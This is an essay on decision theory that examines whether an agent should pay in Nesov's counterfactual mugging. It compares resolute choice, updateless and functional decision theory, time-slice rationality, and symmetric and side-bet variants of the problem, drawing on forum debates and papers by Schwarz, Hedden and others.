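Gauthier's later, narrower test separates Nesov's bet from Parfit's hitchhiker. In that problem, you are dying in the desert, and a driver who can predict your behaviour will take you to the city only if you will pay him $1,000 when you get there. Once you arrive, paying gains you nothing more. But if you pay, you are alive and $1,000 poorer, which is much better than if you had never planned to pay, so you pass the test and should hand over the money.

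In Nesov's bet, paying leaves you $100 worse off than if you had never made the plan. By Gauthier's later test you should therefore refuse, even if you had full notice and sincerely resolved to pay. The predictor would foresee this, so anyone who follows Gauthier's later view would not get the $10,000 on heads. To get it, you have to be willing to carry out a plan that has already turned out badly.

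Other decision theorists reject the idea that plans should guide choices in this way. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* argues that you control only what you do at the present choice point, so what would happen if you chose differently at other times is irrelevant. This is a serious objection to a resolute agent whose only reason for paying is that it decided to yesterday. It applies less clearly to Nesov's bet, where you make just one choice and the reward on heads depends on how you would make it. An agent that pays in this case doesn't have to appeal to choices at other times, but it does have to count a reward that it knows it can no longer get.

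### The reasons compared

These reasons are easiest to tell apart if you vary how much notice you get and whether you can expect later offers. The table covers four situations in which you have lost a bet on Nesov's terms. In the first two, there will be no later offers. "No device" means that you can neither sign a contract nor rewrite your own rule.

| Reason for paying this time | Notice and a binding device | Notice, no device | No notice, more offers expected | No notice, last offer ever |
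| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding contract | Yes, if you signed one | No | No, it can only help with later bets | No |
| Self-modification | Yes, if you made the change in time | No | No, it can only help with later bets | No |
| Reputation | No | No | Yes, if later rewards depend on this payment | No |
| Standing rule | Yes, if you adopted it and have a reason to keep it | Yes, on the same conditions | Only if you already had it and have a reason to keep it | Only if you already had it and have a reason to keep it |
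| Resolute choice | Yes, if you planned to pay | Yes, if you planned to pay | No, you had no plan | No, you had no plan |
| Reflective self-consistency | Yes, if you should follow the rule that was best before the toss | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |

People who say they would pay when more offers are likely may be thinking of their reputation, of what they can infer from today's choice about their later ones, or of the merits of the rule. You can find out which of these reasons moves you by asking whether you would still pay if this were the last offer. If you wouldn't, you were paying for the sake of later offers.

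Suppose two agents who had no advance notice have just lost the last bet of its kind. Years ago, one of them adopted MBlume's rule and came to care about keeping it, while the other has never thought about such questions. They otherwise want the same things and know the same facts about the coin. The standing rule gives the first agent a reason to pay. The second has no such reason, and no argument from an earlier act can provide one. If the argument from reflective self-consistency works, it applies to both agents, because it concerns which decision rule is right and doesn't depend on what either of them did years ago.

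But the refuser's more careful rule, which makes an exception for the bet already lost, doesn't depend on an earlier act either, and under it both agents should refuse.

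## Whether the choice should be judged from before or after the toss

An agent that refuses to pay, making an exception for the bet it has just lost, can argue that it already knows the coin landed tails. The $4,950 that makes paying look attractive is an average over heads and tails, so it includes a payoff from heads that the agent knows it won't receive.

A contributor to the forum pressed this objection in 2019. He argued that after tails, it doesn't matter that a refuser would have missed out on $10,000 had the coin landed heads, so payers can't answer him by repeating that fact. He also thought their appeal to averages was circular. Payers argue that you should take account of outcomes you know didn't happen because people who do so are richer on average. But that average includes the prizes on heads, and counting those after tails assumes the conclusion payers are trying to prove.

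The critic also turned a favourite argument for taking one box against paying. Yudkowsky had defended one-boxing on the grounds that rational agents should win, whatever habits of reasoning they have to give up. The critic replied that once the coin has landed tails, you win by keeping the $100. In Newcomb's problem, acting as if you had committed yourself to one box usually gets you the million, but acting after tails as if you had committed yourself to paying only loses you $100.

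The forum participant who split the bet into two programming tasks had raised the same issue in 2009. He asked at which moment, and so with what information, we should choose the best program. He thought it obvious that knowing more about the world lets you write a better program.

In ordinary decisions, free information never makes a good chooser worse off on average, but in Nesov's bet it can. Suppose the predictor hides the coin and asks you to sign a form that costs you $100 if the coin shows tails. An evidential decision theorist signs, because signing is excellent evidence that the predictor foresaw it, and expects to gain $4,950. If the predictor shows the coin before asking, the same agent refuses on tails, the predictor foresees this, and the agent expects $0. The agent should therefore be willing to pay up to $4,950 not to see the coin. Someone who refuses to pay the lost bet can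 accept all this and still say that, once the coin is visibly tails, refusing saves $100.

### Two rules that both pass the test

Reflection doesn't settle the dispute, because an agent can review its rule from before or after the toss. A payer that scores rules by the probabilities from before the toss will approve of paying, and a refuser that scores them knowing the coin landed tails will approve of refusing.

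Consistency therefore requires you to pay only if you also assume that the right probabilities are the ones from before the toss. You might justify this assumption by saying that you care about the version of yourself who saw heads, but the critic asked why anyone should care about someone who doesn't exist. We can at least imagine an agent that cares about another possible self only if, for all it knows, it might be that self. This agent's values are consistent, and it refuses to pay on tails because it then knows that it isn't the one who saw heads.

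You might also pay because you aren't sure who is right. Say you give a probability x to the view that you should judge from before the toss, which makes paying $4,950 better than refusing, and otherwise think that paying loses you $100. Paying is the better choice if

x × $4,950 > (1 − x) × $100,

which holds when x is above about 2%. The critic suggested a figure of 1 in 50 and agreed that this would be a good reason to pay in real life. But it only tells you how to act while you are in doubt, and he wanted to know which view is correct.

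### Whether the agent really knows

The objection assumes that the agent knows how the coin landed. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a forum post from August 2025, rejects this assumption. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, given that a predictor may be running the same procedure.

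In the post's version, the predictor works by simulating you. If the coin lands heads, the predictor runs a copy of you, and a simulated predictor tells the copy that the coin landed tails. The copy's experiences are just like yours, so when you hear "tails" you can't tell whether you are the copy. On this account, the probability that the coin really landed tails is still one half.

The post illustrates this with an example in which you wake up in a white room. An hour ago, a fair coin toss determined whether you would be put in this room or an identical one, and you have forgotten which. A box in front of you contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. You should obviously take the box. Asking whether you should take it if the coin landed tails is pointless, because you can't tell how it landed.

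If Nesov's bet were like this, an agent could update on everything it knew and still pay. But in *Counterfactual Mugging* the predictor only has to compute what you would do, which may not require a copy that has experiences. One commenter on the 2025 post argued similarly about a related problem: if the predictor carefully analyses your brain instead of simulating you, you have no particular reason to think you might be a copy, yet functional decision theory seems to recommend the same choice. Another commenter, a defender of the theory, agreed that it doesn't require agents to wonder whether they are in a simulation.

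A further problem is that Nesov's predictor never lies, but the one in the simulation tells the copy that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. The post makes a good case for paying in a bet where you can't trust the announcement, but you can trust it in Nesov's bet.

### Choosing how to reason

One defender of paying replied to the critic that we think about decision theory in advance to guide choices we haven't yet faced. When we compare rules in advance, both results of the toss are possible, and the rule of paying has the higher expected value. He added that we can't state the problem without mentioning heads, because otherwise a stranger is asking for $100 for no reason.

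He also accused refusers of arguing in a circle. Suppose an evidential decision theorist decides which rule to follow in future by scoring each one on how much its acts will be worth in each situation, as evidential decision theory measures worth in that situation. Evidential decision theory is bound to win, because it always picks the act that scores highest on that measure. A causal decision theorist can vindicate causal decision theory in the same way, and so can a follower of any other rule who uses that rule to do the scoring.

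To avoid this, he proposed asking how much you expect to gain, by your own present estimate, if you adopt the rule now. A causal or evidential decision theorist who asks this before losing any bets should switch to an updateless rule, at least for predictions that nobody has made yet. He argued that we should judge a way of making decisions by its results, even though we don't accept beliefs because they are profitable, since a way of making decisions is supposed to get good results.

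He is right that refusers can't show their rule is best by scoring it this way. But a refuser who has just lost may only want to know what to do with this $100, not which rule is best, and for that it seems natural to use everything they know. The critic admitted that he had no argument from first principles for starting there. He thought most people do, and he wanted a reason strong enough to change their minds.

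The defender's question doesn't clearly provide a reason to judge the choice from before the toss. If you first consider the bet when tails is already showing, the rule you would gain most by adopting now is the refuser's, which makes an exception for this bet. The defender came close to granting this when he said that his argument favours paying except in some finite set of bets that you already know about when you choose your rule. He also accepted that the argument would mean nothing to an agent with no interest in thinking ahead.

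His argument works better for someone who reads about Nesov's bet today and meets a predictor next year. That person chose a rule before knowing how the coin would land, and they will pay if they still accept the rule when they lose. The critic replied that Nesov's agent hasn't thought about the bet ahead of time, and that this is a key part of the problem. He also pointed out that you can think about a decision in advance without agreeing to ignore what you learn in the meantime.

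### Plans that are better to choose than to carry out

The defender expects an agent to act on the rule that looks best in advance. Schwarz doubts that the best plan and the best acts always match, even for an agent that learns nothing along the way. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* he examines Newcomb Insurance, a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed.

You face Newcomb's problem with smaller sums. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, you must bet on whether the predictor was right about you. If you bet that it was right, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that it was wrong, you win $75 or lose $25. You have four possible plans.

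| Plan | If the predictor expected one box | If the predictor expected two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box, bet that it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take two boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take two boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If q is your confidence that the predictor was right, betting that it was right is worth 25q − 75(1 − q) = 100q − 75, and betting that it was wrong is worth 75 − 100q. The first bet is better if q is above 75%. You are almost certain that the predictor was right, so you will bet that it was.

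When you choose between the boxes, you already know how you will bet. If you intend to take one box, you can be confident that the predictor expected this, so you expect to get $125. If you took both instead, you would lose the bet and end up with $25. A causal decision theorist can therefore take one box and then bet that the predictor was right, and each choice makes sense at the time. Taking both boxes can also be stable in this way, but it yields only $25, and Schwarz thinks you should pick the better option. Yet whatever the predictor did, you would have ended up with $50 more by taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong.

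In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (causal decision theory), Schwarz makes the mismatch sharper by letting you toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that you will toss the coin, but not how it will land. If you had to choose a whole plan, you could rationally settle only on tossing the coin and betting that the predictor was wrong. This plan is worth $125 if the opaque box is full and $25 if it is empty, and the two are equally likely, so you expect $75. If you choose one step at a time, he argues, you should take one box and bet that the predictor was right, which gives you an expected $125.

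So you should choose a plan that you shouldn't carry out, and if you could bind your later choice, you would do better not to. This result relies on Schwarz's preferred version of causal decision theory. A more permissive version he also discusses would allow you to carry out the plan. He explains the mismatch by saying that you control only the choice in front of you.

Newcomb Insurance weakens the idea that an agent must be at fault if its best plan calls for something other than its best act. It doesn't prove that Nesov's agent should refuse to pay, because Schwarz is discussing agents that learn nothing relevant between their choices, whereas Nesov's agent learns how the coin landed. But if the best plan and the best act can differ even when the agent learns nothing new, it is less surprising that they differ in Nesov's bet, where the agent learns that the profitable half of the plan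 no longer applies. A payer who rejects causal decision theory can reply that Newcomb Insurance is just another problem for that theory, which is roughly how Ahmed uses it.

### Profitable dispositions and single acts

*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) objects more directly to the kind of reasoning that supports paying. In its example, a blackmailer can ruin you by revealing a secret but will keep quiet if you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and you will never face a situation like this again. Functional decision theory says you should refuse, because blackmailers tend not to target people who wouldn't pay. Schwarz thinks this advice is insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

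He accepts that people who refuse to pay blackmailers may do better over their lives. But he says this depends on whether you compare only people who face the same choice, or also take into account which choices different people end up facing.

The same ambiguity affects Nesov's bet. Suppose the predictor makes offers to 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, and half the coins in each group land tails. In total, the payers gain $4,950,000 and the refusers gain nothing. Among the people the predictor asks for money, every refuser is $100 better off than every payer. Schwarz said in a comment under his post that he preferred to test theories by how well they do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. Refusing does better on that test, but he admitted that he couldn't prove his test was the better one.

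An engineer who had to build an agent before the toss would care about the total across both results. Schwarz grants that it is sensible to ask which agent to build, but adds that the answer depends on the environment. If someone were punishing agents that follow functional decision theory, an engineer would be wise not to build one. If you only want an agent that resists blackmail, you could give it enough pride to prefer ruin to paying.

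In reply to the blackmail objection, one reader relayed an argument from LessWrong that the person being blackmailed might be only a hypothetical version of you, and that your decision whether to pay determines whether you are real. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. That seems right, and it applies equally to someone who has lost Nesov's bet. Paying can't make you someone for whom the coin landed heads, though it can show what you would have received if it had.

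Other philosophers share Schwarz's view. *Functional Decision Theory*, an essay by another critic, claims that only a handful of academic decision theorists accept the theory. This is an opponent's estimate, and the number of supporters wouldn't settle the argument.

### Your later self as another person

The demand for consistency over time assumes that you owe your earlier judgement something you don't owe a stranger's. Hedden rejects this in *Time-Slice Rationality*. A time-slice is a person at one moment. Hedden argues that what you should believe at that moment doesn't depend directly on what you believed at other times, and that you should treat your beliefs about your own past or future opinions the same way as your beliefs about other people's.

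Hedden begins with a physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. This looks irrational, but disagreement among physicists at a conference does not. Hedden thinks the difference lies in their evidence. The physicists at the conference have different evidence, so they can reasonably reach different conclusions. The fickle physicist has the same evidence all day, so he should hold the same view all day, but he has no separate duty to agree with his earlier self.

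One of Hedden's arguments uses a machine that destroys a traveller in New York and creates an exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original traveller. But we don't have to settle that to know what the duplicates should believe, because that depends only on the evidence each has now.

Hedden's view also answers a standard argument for consistency over time. If your beliefs change in the wrong way, a bookmaker can offer you a series of bets, each acceptable when you make it, that together are certain to lose you money. Hedden compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. That result doesn't show that either chose irrationally. In the same way, he argues, two time-slices of a person can each choose rationally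 and together lose money, because rational requirements apply to single decisions, not to sequences of them.

Hedden's paper is mainly about belief, and his rule for belief helps to locate the disagreement about Nesov's bet. He thinks there is a uniquely rational prior, P, and that at any time you should believe a claim H to the degree

P(H | E),

where E is all your evidence at that time. On tails, E includes the result, so your probability for heads should be zero. This rule makes no mention of your earlier beliefs, so a payer can't escape it by denying that you have a duty to update from one moment to the next. But an updateless agent can accept the rule. It believes the coin landed tails like everyone else, and then uses P without E to decide what to do. What Hedden says about belief doesn't rule that out.

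DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, extends the view to choices. He treats you before the toss and you afterwards as two decision-makers with the same values but different evidence. Your earlier self can bind your later self if it has the means, but merely intending to pay doesn't bind you, any more than endorsing a social norm binds other people. Someone might object that the later self should choose the most profitable policy. He replies that paying is the most profitable policy only according to the prior, so telling the later self to use the prior assumes what the payer has to prove.

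DiGiovanni also applies this to Parfit's hitchhiker. Joe Carlsmith had pointed out that in the desert you would gladly rig a bomb to blow off your arm if you later didn't pay the driver, and had asked why you shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to the driver meeting your mother in the city and demanding that she burn $5. She values your survival as much as you do, but you are already safe and the driver is harmless, so it would be strange to ask why she doesn't just burn the money.

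A commenter on his essay suggested that someone could hold this view and take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the box is closed, but refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging. DiGiovanni also accepts that it may be worth convincing yourself ahead of time that updateless choice is rational, because the belief would be useful whether or not it is true.

Other philosophers think Hedden goes too far. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that some rational requirements extend over time because they govern processes. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, responds that any requirements on processes such as reasoning derive from more basic requirements on single moments. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends at least one norm that extends over time, the requirement to fill in the details of partial plans.

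Even if Hedden's critics are right, justifying payment requires a more specific duty. A duty to reason well over time doesn't settle whether to set aside the result of a coin toss. A duty to fill in your plans is closer to what is needed, but Nesov's agent had no plan about predictors to fill in. If the agent had a very general plan, such as making as much money as possible, we would still have to ask whether to judge the means from before or after the toss.

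### How far back to go

If you accept that you should judge the choice from some earlier point, you still need to know how early. With a coin, the moment before the toss seems the obvious point, but some versions of the bet have no such moment.

Suppose the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for $100 because the digit is odd, and it would have given you $10,000 had the digit been even, provided you would pay when it is odd. The world in which you win is now mathematically impossible. Before you work out the digit, you may think odd and even equally likely, and paying then looks like a very good policy. At Nesov's stakes, it looks good as long as you give "even" a probability above 1 in 101. If you act on everything you work out, extra time to think can therefore lose you money.

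Anyone who knows what pi is knows that its first digit is 3, and the defender of paying agreed that it would be sensible to refuse a bet on that digit. His other example was the fifth digit, which someone who learnt 3.14159 at school knows but someone who remembers only 3.14 doesn't. If both judge by what they knew yesterday, the person who remembers only 3.14 should pay and the one who learnt 3.14159 should refuse. If the latter judges by what she knew before she learnt the digits, she should pay too. The defender thought we couldn't say outright that either answer was right or wrong, because it depends on the prior.

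An updateless, reflectively consistent agent can refuse to pay a lost bet on a coin for the same reason. If its prior already gives tails a probability of 1, paying has an expected value of −$100.

The defender accepted this, but he asked who would build an agent with such a prior. Only someone who already knew how the coin had landed, and didn't act updatelessly about it, would do so. When a causal decision theorist rewrites itself to become updateless, its prior includes what it knows at that moment, and this determines which lost bets it will later pay. That is a plausible account of where priors come from, but it doesn't tell us which prior Nesov's agent should use. If the agent hears the predictor before it first thinks about how to make decisions, its prior may already include the loss.

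Judging the choice from an even earlier point causes different problems. Schwarz imagines a man who is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So according to the theory, he should have children, even though he already exists and his decision can't change that. A commenter argued that the case is impossible if every father's choice must match his son's. Schwarz replied that he meant the connections in his cases to be very reliable, not perfect.

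This man was never in a position to wonder whether he would come to exist. DiGiovanni makes the same point about himself, noting that he never floated in a void waiting to find out whether he would exist. With a coin toss, you can at least say that an earlier version of you would have wanted you to pay, but this man had no earlier self who could have wanted that.

### Agents that have to learn

The defender didn't think an isolated case could settle much. He argued that no agent starts out perfect, so we should expect it to make some mistakes before it finds a good way to choose. If an agent refuses a few offers and then starts paying, we can't conclude that the refusals were irrational, because they may have been reasonable given its prior, but it clearly shouldn't go on refusing forever.

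Suppose an agent refuses the first m offers and pays from then on. After n offers, its expected average gain per offer is

$4,950 × (n − m)/n.

If an agent refuses the first ten offers and accepts the rest, it gives up an expected $49,500. After 1,000 offers its average is $4,900.50, and after 100,000 it is about $4,949.50. However many times the agent refused at the start, its average approaches $4,950 as the offers continue. An agent that always refuses has an average of zero. By this standard, permanent refusal is a serious failure, but no particular refusal changes the long-run average.

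The critic was asking about a single offer, not a series. If an agent may refuse a finite number of times, this seemed to him to mean that it may refuse the only offer it ever gets. The defender agreed, but added that in a truly isolated case any other behaviour would be just as reasonable, since the agent has had no chance to learn.

The critic replied that an agent could learn about these bets without facing one, by watching other people or hearing from someone trustworthy. That seems right, since you don't have to lose money yourself to understand how a predictor works. The defender suggested that an agent that learned this way would be generalising from similar situations, so it would probably behave much as if it had faced them itself. This may explain why such an agent would pay. But as the critic said, studying a series of bets to understand learning doesn't oblige us to treat every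 problem as a series.

The defender still thought paying was right, though he had become pessimistic about updateless theories. He said that many details of his argument fail for agents with limited time and computing power, which have to work out how to reason as they go. So even a supporter of paying doesn't claim that a single refusal proves an agent irrational. Someone who has lost the only bet they will ever be offered should pay if they ought to judge from before the toss and refuse if they ought to judge from now, and reflective self-consistency doesn't determine which viewpoint they should take.

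### A hand for a life

A loss of $100 is small enough that people might pay out of curiosity, pride or doubt, so the critic proposed a case with higher stakes. Suppose that if the coin had landed heads, you would have been dying, and the predictor would have saved you only if you were someone who would let it cut off your hand on tails. The coin landed tails, you are healthy, and the predictor asks for your hand. The critic expected that you would be very tempted to keep your hand.

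Giving up the hand is easy to defend as a policy. A refuser has an even chance of dying, while a payer has an even chance of losing a hand. Before the toss, anyone who would agree to an amputation to save their life should prefer to be a payer. But once you know you aren't dying, giving up the hand would save nobody.

The defender replied with an example. In it, someone has been willing to risk great harm to save your life, trusting that you would do the same for them, and you can now prevent their death by sacrificing your hand. He thought this was a good deal, because it could just as well have been your life at stake. Many people would agree, but they would also be saving a living person and honouring that person's trust. The critic objected that the example has no force for an agent that doesn't care about its counterfactual selves.

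Doubt about which view is right also gives less reason to pay at these stakes. If dying is r times as bad as losing a hand, doubt alone justifies paying only if you assign a probability above 2/(r + 1) to the view that you should judge from before the toss. That threshold is about 2% at Nesov's ratio of a hundred to one, about 18% if r is 10, and 50% if r is 3. So someone who hands over $100 because they are slightly unsure about decision theory can consistently refuse to give up a hand.

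A payer can say that reluctance to lose a hand is to be expected, and that before the toss the same person would have begged for the arrangement. This is a fair reply, since people often shrink from painful things they have good reason to do. But someone who shrinks from a life-saving operation would still benefit from having it, whereas the payer can only point to what would have happened if the coin had landed heads.

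## Arguments that try to show a gain in the actual outcome

Chris Leong, who raised the objection from updating in 2019, wanted a reason to pay that didn't rely on an outcome he knew hadn't happened. Within days he found one that persuaded him, a version of the bet in which payers end up richer however the coin lands. Another forum member, cousin_it, had thought of it independently. Their discussion also produced a side bet that turns a payer's average gain into a certain one. Another argument is that whoever hears "tails" may be a model inside the predictor, in which case paying could earn the reward.

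### A bet that pays on both sides

Leong called the new version the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. The predictor asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands. Whether or not you pay, it then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. You can follow any of four policies.

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected value before the toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
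| Pay on both sides | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the coin lands tails, keeping your $100 leaves you $100 better off than paying, whatever the predictor has foreseen about heads. The same reasoning applies if the coin lands heads. Yet someone who keeps the money in both cases is certain to gain nothing, while someone who pays in both cases is certain to gain $9,900. This is a prisoner's dilemma between you and the person you would have been had the coin landed differently.

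Payers no longer need to say which moment the choice should be judged from, because they get the same amount whichever way the bet turns out, whatever the probabilities. In 2020 Leong described a similar bet on the 10,000th digit of pi. The predictor tells you whether the digit is odd or even, asks for $100, and rewards you if you would have paid on being told the opposite. One of the two announcements is mathematically impossible, but the predictor can still work out how you would respond to it. A payer gains $9,900 whatever the digit is, so payers don't need to settle how much mathematics to forget when judging the choice.

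cousin_it couldn't think of any situation where the reverse happens, so that an agent that ignores outcomes it has ruled out is certain to do better than one that doesn't. He took this as evidence that ignoring them is less rational. Leong concluded that we should evaluate policies instead of single acts. Once we do that, he thought, paying in Nesov's bet is the natural choice for anyone with a reasonable attitude to risk. He considered a compromise, on which you take the other side of the coin into account only in cases that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, but rejected it as unprincipled.

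### Why the certain gain doesn't carry over

A commenter replied that he would pay in the symmetrical bet and could still refuse in Nesov's. In the symmetrical bet, he would make his choice in the same way on tails as on heads, and the result of the toss gives him no reason to choose differently. He compared this to playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, where you would expect to make the same choice even if your room had green walls and your copy's had blue ones. So if he pays on tails, he would almost certainly have paid on heads, the predictor will have foreseen this, and he will get $10,000 in the actual world. He can therefore have a reason to pay without caring about the person who would have seen heads.

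The link between the two choices doesn't have to be strong. Let a be your estimate of the chance that you would have paid on heads if you pay on tails, and b your estimate if you refuse on tails. Paying is better in evidential terms when

(a − b) × $10,000 > $100,

which holds if a is more than one percentage point higher than b. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays. In Nesov's bet, the predictor asks for nothing on heads, so there is no choice on heads for your payment to be evidence about, and no reward on tails for it to predict. The same theorist refuses there without any inconsistency.

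The symmetrical bet is two of Nesov's bets on the same coin, one in each direction. If the coin lands tails, you pay $100 on the bet you lost and collect $10,000 on the bet you won. Paying only on tails has the same payoffs as paying in Nesov's version, $10,000 on heads and −$100 on tails. Paying on both sides guarantees a profit because you hold both bets and the winnings from one cover the loss on the other, whereas Nesov's agent holds only the bet it lost.

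Leong conceded that paying in the symmetrical bet doesn't commit you to paying in the original. He still thought the symmetrical bet refuted a principle that many refusers rely on, that you should consider only the possibilities consistent with what you know. But the commenter's reasoning is consistent with that principle. The commenter accepts that the coin landed tails but doesn't yet know what the predictor foresaw, which is a fact about the actual world.

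Leong later agreed with the commenter and suggested a repair in which the predictor asks for $200 on tails but only $100 on heads. The two choices are then no longer identical, so an agent that decides consistently might pay on one side and refuse on the other. Someone who pays on both would still get $9,800 or $9,900.

The repair doesn't seem to help much. An extra $100 is small compared with $10,000, and most people who would pay one price would also pay the other. Paying $200 is still better in evidential terms if it raises your estimated chance of having paid on heads by more than two percentage points. If the two choices really were unconnected, paying on tails would just lose you $200. You could then recommend paying only as part of a policy that looks good before the toss, and someone who refuses to pay has already rejected that way of judging.

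Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness*, which predates Leong's post, distinguishes all-upside cases, where you receive the gain, from mixed-upside cases such as Nesov's bet, where other possible selves receive it. The symmetrical bet is an all-upside case for an agent whose choices on the two sides are correlated.

Demski also observes that one can build decision theories that act like an updateless theory in all-upside cases but not in mixed-upside ones. He thinks a natural theory is unlikely to do the reverse. So if you accept the reasons for paying in Nesov's bet, you should probably pay in the symmetrical one too, but it doesn't follow from paying in the symmetrical bet that you should pay in Nesov's.

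The symmetrical bet creates a serious problem for causal decision theorists. They refuse on both sides because the predictor has already made its prediction, so they are certain to end up with nothing. But they face much the same difficulty in Newcomb's problem, and it doesn't affect anyone who refuses to pay Nesov's predictor only because paying gains nothing in the actual outcome.

### A dollar against a million

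Leong later revised the bet in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, which he had posted by 1 May 2026. Ihor Kendiukhov's essay *On The Independence Axiom*, online by 11 March that year, prompted him to return to the subject. Kendiukhov quotes a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who claimed that every argument he knew for maximising expected utility assumes that you stop caring about possible worlds where an observation went differently. Leong wanted a case that clearly shows what you can lose by no longer caring about those worlds.

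The predictor tosses a coin, predicts what you would have chosen had it landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains the game, tells you how the coin landed and asks you for $1. After you decide, it opens the envelope. If it predicted that you wouldn't have paid in the other case, it does $1 million worth of damage to you. Someone who would always pay therefore loses $1, and someone who would always refuse loses $1 million.

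One reader answered that he would keep his dollar, because the other result never happened and nobody would be punished. He misunderstood this version of the bet, in which the envelope describes what he would have done if the other result had happened, but the damage occurs in the actual case. Another reader pointed out that the predictor would have foreseen the refusal he had just announced and would punish him.

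The new stakes make paying much more attractive, but for the same reason as before. On evidential grounds, paying is now worthwhile if it raises your estimate of the chance that you paid in the other case by more than one in a million. A refuser who pays the dollar to avoid losing $1 million is protecting money in the actual outcome. A causal decision theorist still refuses, because the envelope is already sealed.

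Replacing the reward with a threat also introduces a distraction. One commenter noted that, on Yudkowsky's view, you should accept bribes but not give in to extortion, because paying people who threaten you encourages more threats. Leong replied that we should assume nobody will ever know, that you can't discourage the predictor, and that it will never do anything similar again. Refusing then has no deterrent value, but the earlier version with a $10,000 reward didn't need these assumptions. Another reader asked what the new version should change for someone who already accepts that their theory loses money to such predictors. The new version gives that person a larger loss to accept, but no new reason to pay in Nesov's bet.

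Garrabrant called expected utility maximisation itself a mistake, which goes further than Leong's example requires. Kendiukhov agrees, arguing that the theory's independence axiom makes agents evaluate each branch separately. (The axiom requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, mixing the same third possibility into both shouldn't change your preference.) But paying Nesov's predictor is incompatible only with evaluating the act on tails by itself. An agent can pay and still maximise expected utility, as Dai's does, if it assigns utilities to whole policies.

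### A side bet on the same coin

The side bet, which appeared in a comment in the 2019 discussion, keeps Nesov's payoffs but lets both a payer and a refuser bet on the coin at even odds before the toss. A refuser who stakes some amount X on heads wins X if the coin lands heads and loses X if it lands tails. Whatever X is, the payer can stake X − $5,050 on heads or, if that amount is negative, $5,050 − X on tails.

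The payer's total on heads is

$10,000 + (X − $5,050) = X + $4,950,

and on tails it is

−$100 − (X − $5,050) = −X + $4,950.

In both cases the payer has exactly $4,950 more than the refuser. In the simplest example, the refuser makes no side bet, so X is zero, and the payer stakes $5,050 on tails. On heads, the payer loses the stake but receives $10,000 from the predictor, which leaves $4,950. On tails, the payer wins $5,050 and pays the predictor $100, which also leaves $4,950.

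The comment correctly adds that a refuser can never arrange the reverse. A side bet at even odds moves money from one side of the coin to the other without changing the sum of the two results, which is always $9,900 for a payer and zero for a refuser. A refuser can therefore do better than a payer on one side, but can't do as well on both.

For a fair coin with a reward of r and a payment of c, a payer who stakes (r + c)/2 on tails ends up with (r − c)/2 whichever way the coin lands. With Nesov's amounts, any stake of more than $100 and less than $10,000 guarantees a profit. A $200 stake, for example, leaves the payer with $9,800 on heads and $100 on tails.

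This is a good answer to someone who would rather be a refuser because they dislike risk. Samuelson's colleague could reduce his risk by making many small bets, but here one extra bet removes it completely. A payer who finds somebody willing to bet at even odds can turn an expected $4,950 into a certain $4,950.

Leong objected that Nesov's agent has no opportunity to place a side bet. It hears of the game and the result together, and by then nobody who knows the result will offer it even odds. If it had enough notice to place the bet, it might also have time to commit to paying.

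The sequence matters even for an agent that gets advance notice. Suppose you have staked $5,050 on tails and the coin lands tails. You collect your winnings, and then the predictor asks for $100. You finish with $4,950 if you pay and $5,050 if you refuse. The gain in the actual outcome comes from the side bet, and paying the predictor reduces it by $100.

A payer can reply that the side bet would have been a pure gamble without a readiness to pay. Someone who stakes $5,050 on tails and would refuse to pay wins $5,050 on tails and loses $5,050 on heads, for an average of zero. This is a good reason not to place the bet unless you expect to pay. But the $5,050 loss occurs only on heads, and you now know the coin landed tails. The side bet makes the policy of paying profitable however the coin lands, but it doesn't make the payment itself profitable on tails.

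### The possibility that you are the model

Of these arguments, only the simulation argument is meant to show that the payment itself brings a gain in Nesov's own bet. If the predictor runs a model of you that hears "tails" when the coin lands heads, you may be that model, and your payment would earn the real person $10,000. If you are equally likely to be the model or the real person, paying is worth $4,950, the same as before the toss. But even if the predictor were willing to mislead a model about the coin, the argument would need further assumptions about what the model wants and how many models there are.

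The model won't receive the $10,000 and may exist for only a few seconds, so a purely selfish model would have no reason to hand over even imaginary money for someone else's benefit. One defender of the argument replied that "what is best for me" should mean what is best for anyone with my identity, including the person I am modeled on. His opponent thought continuity mattered too, and said he wouldn't agree to be thrown into the sun in exchange for a perfect simulation. The argument therefore works only for agents that care about their originals. Caring about your original is easier to defend than caring about a person who doesn't exist, because the original is real if you are the model, but it still goes beyond ordinary self-interest.

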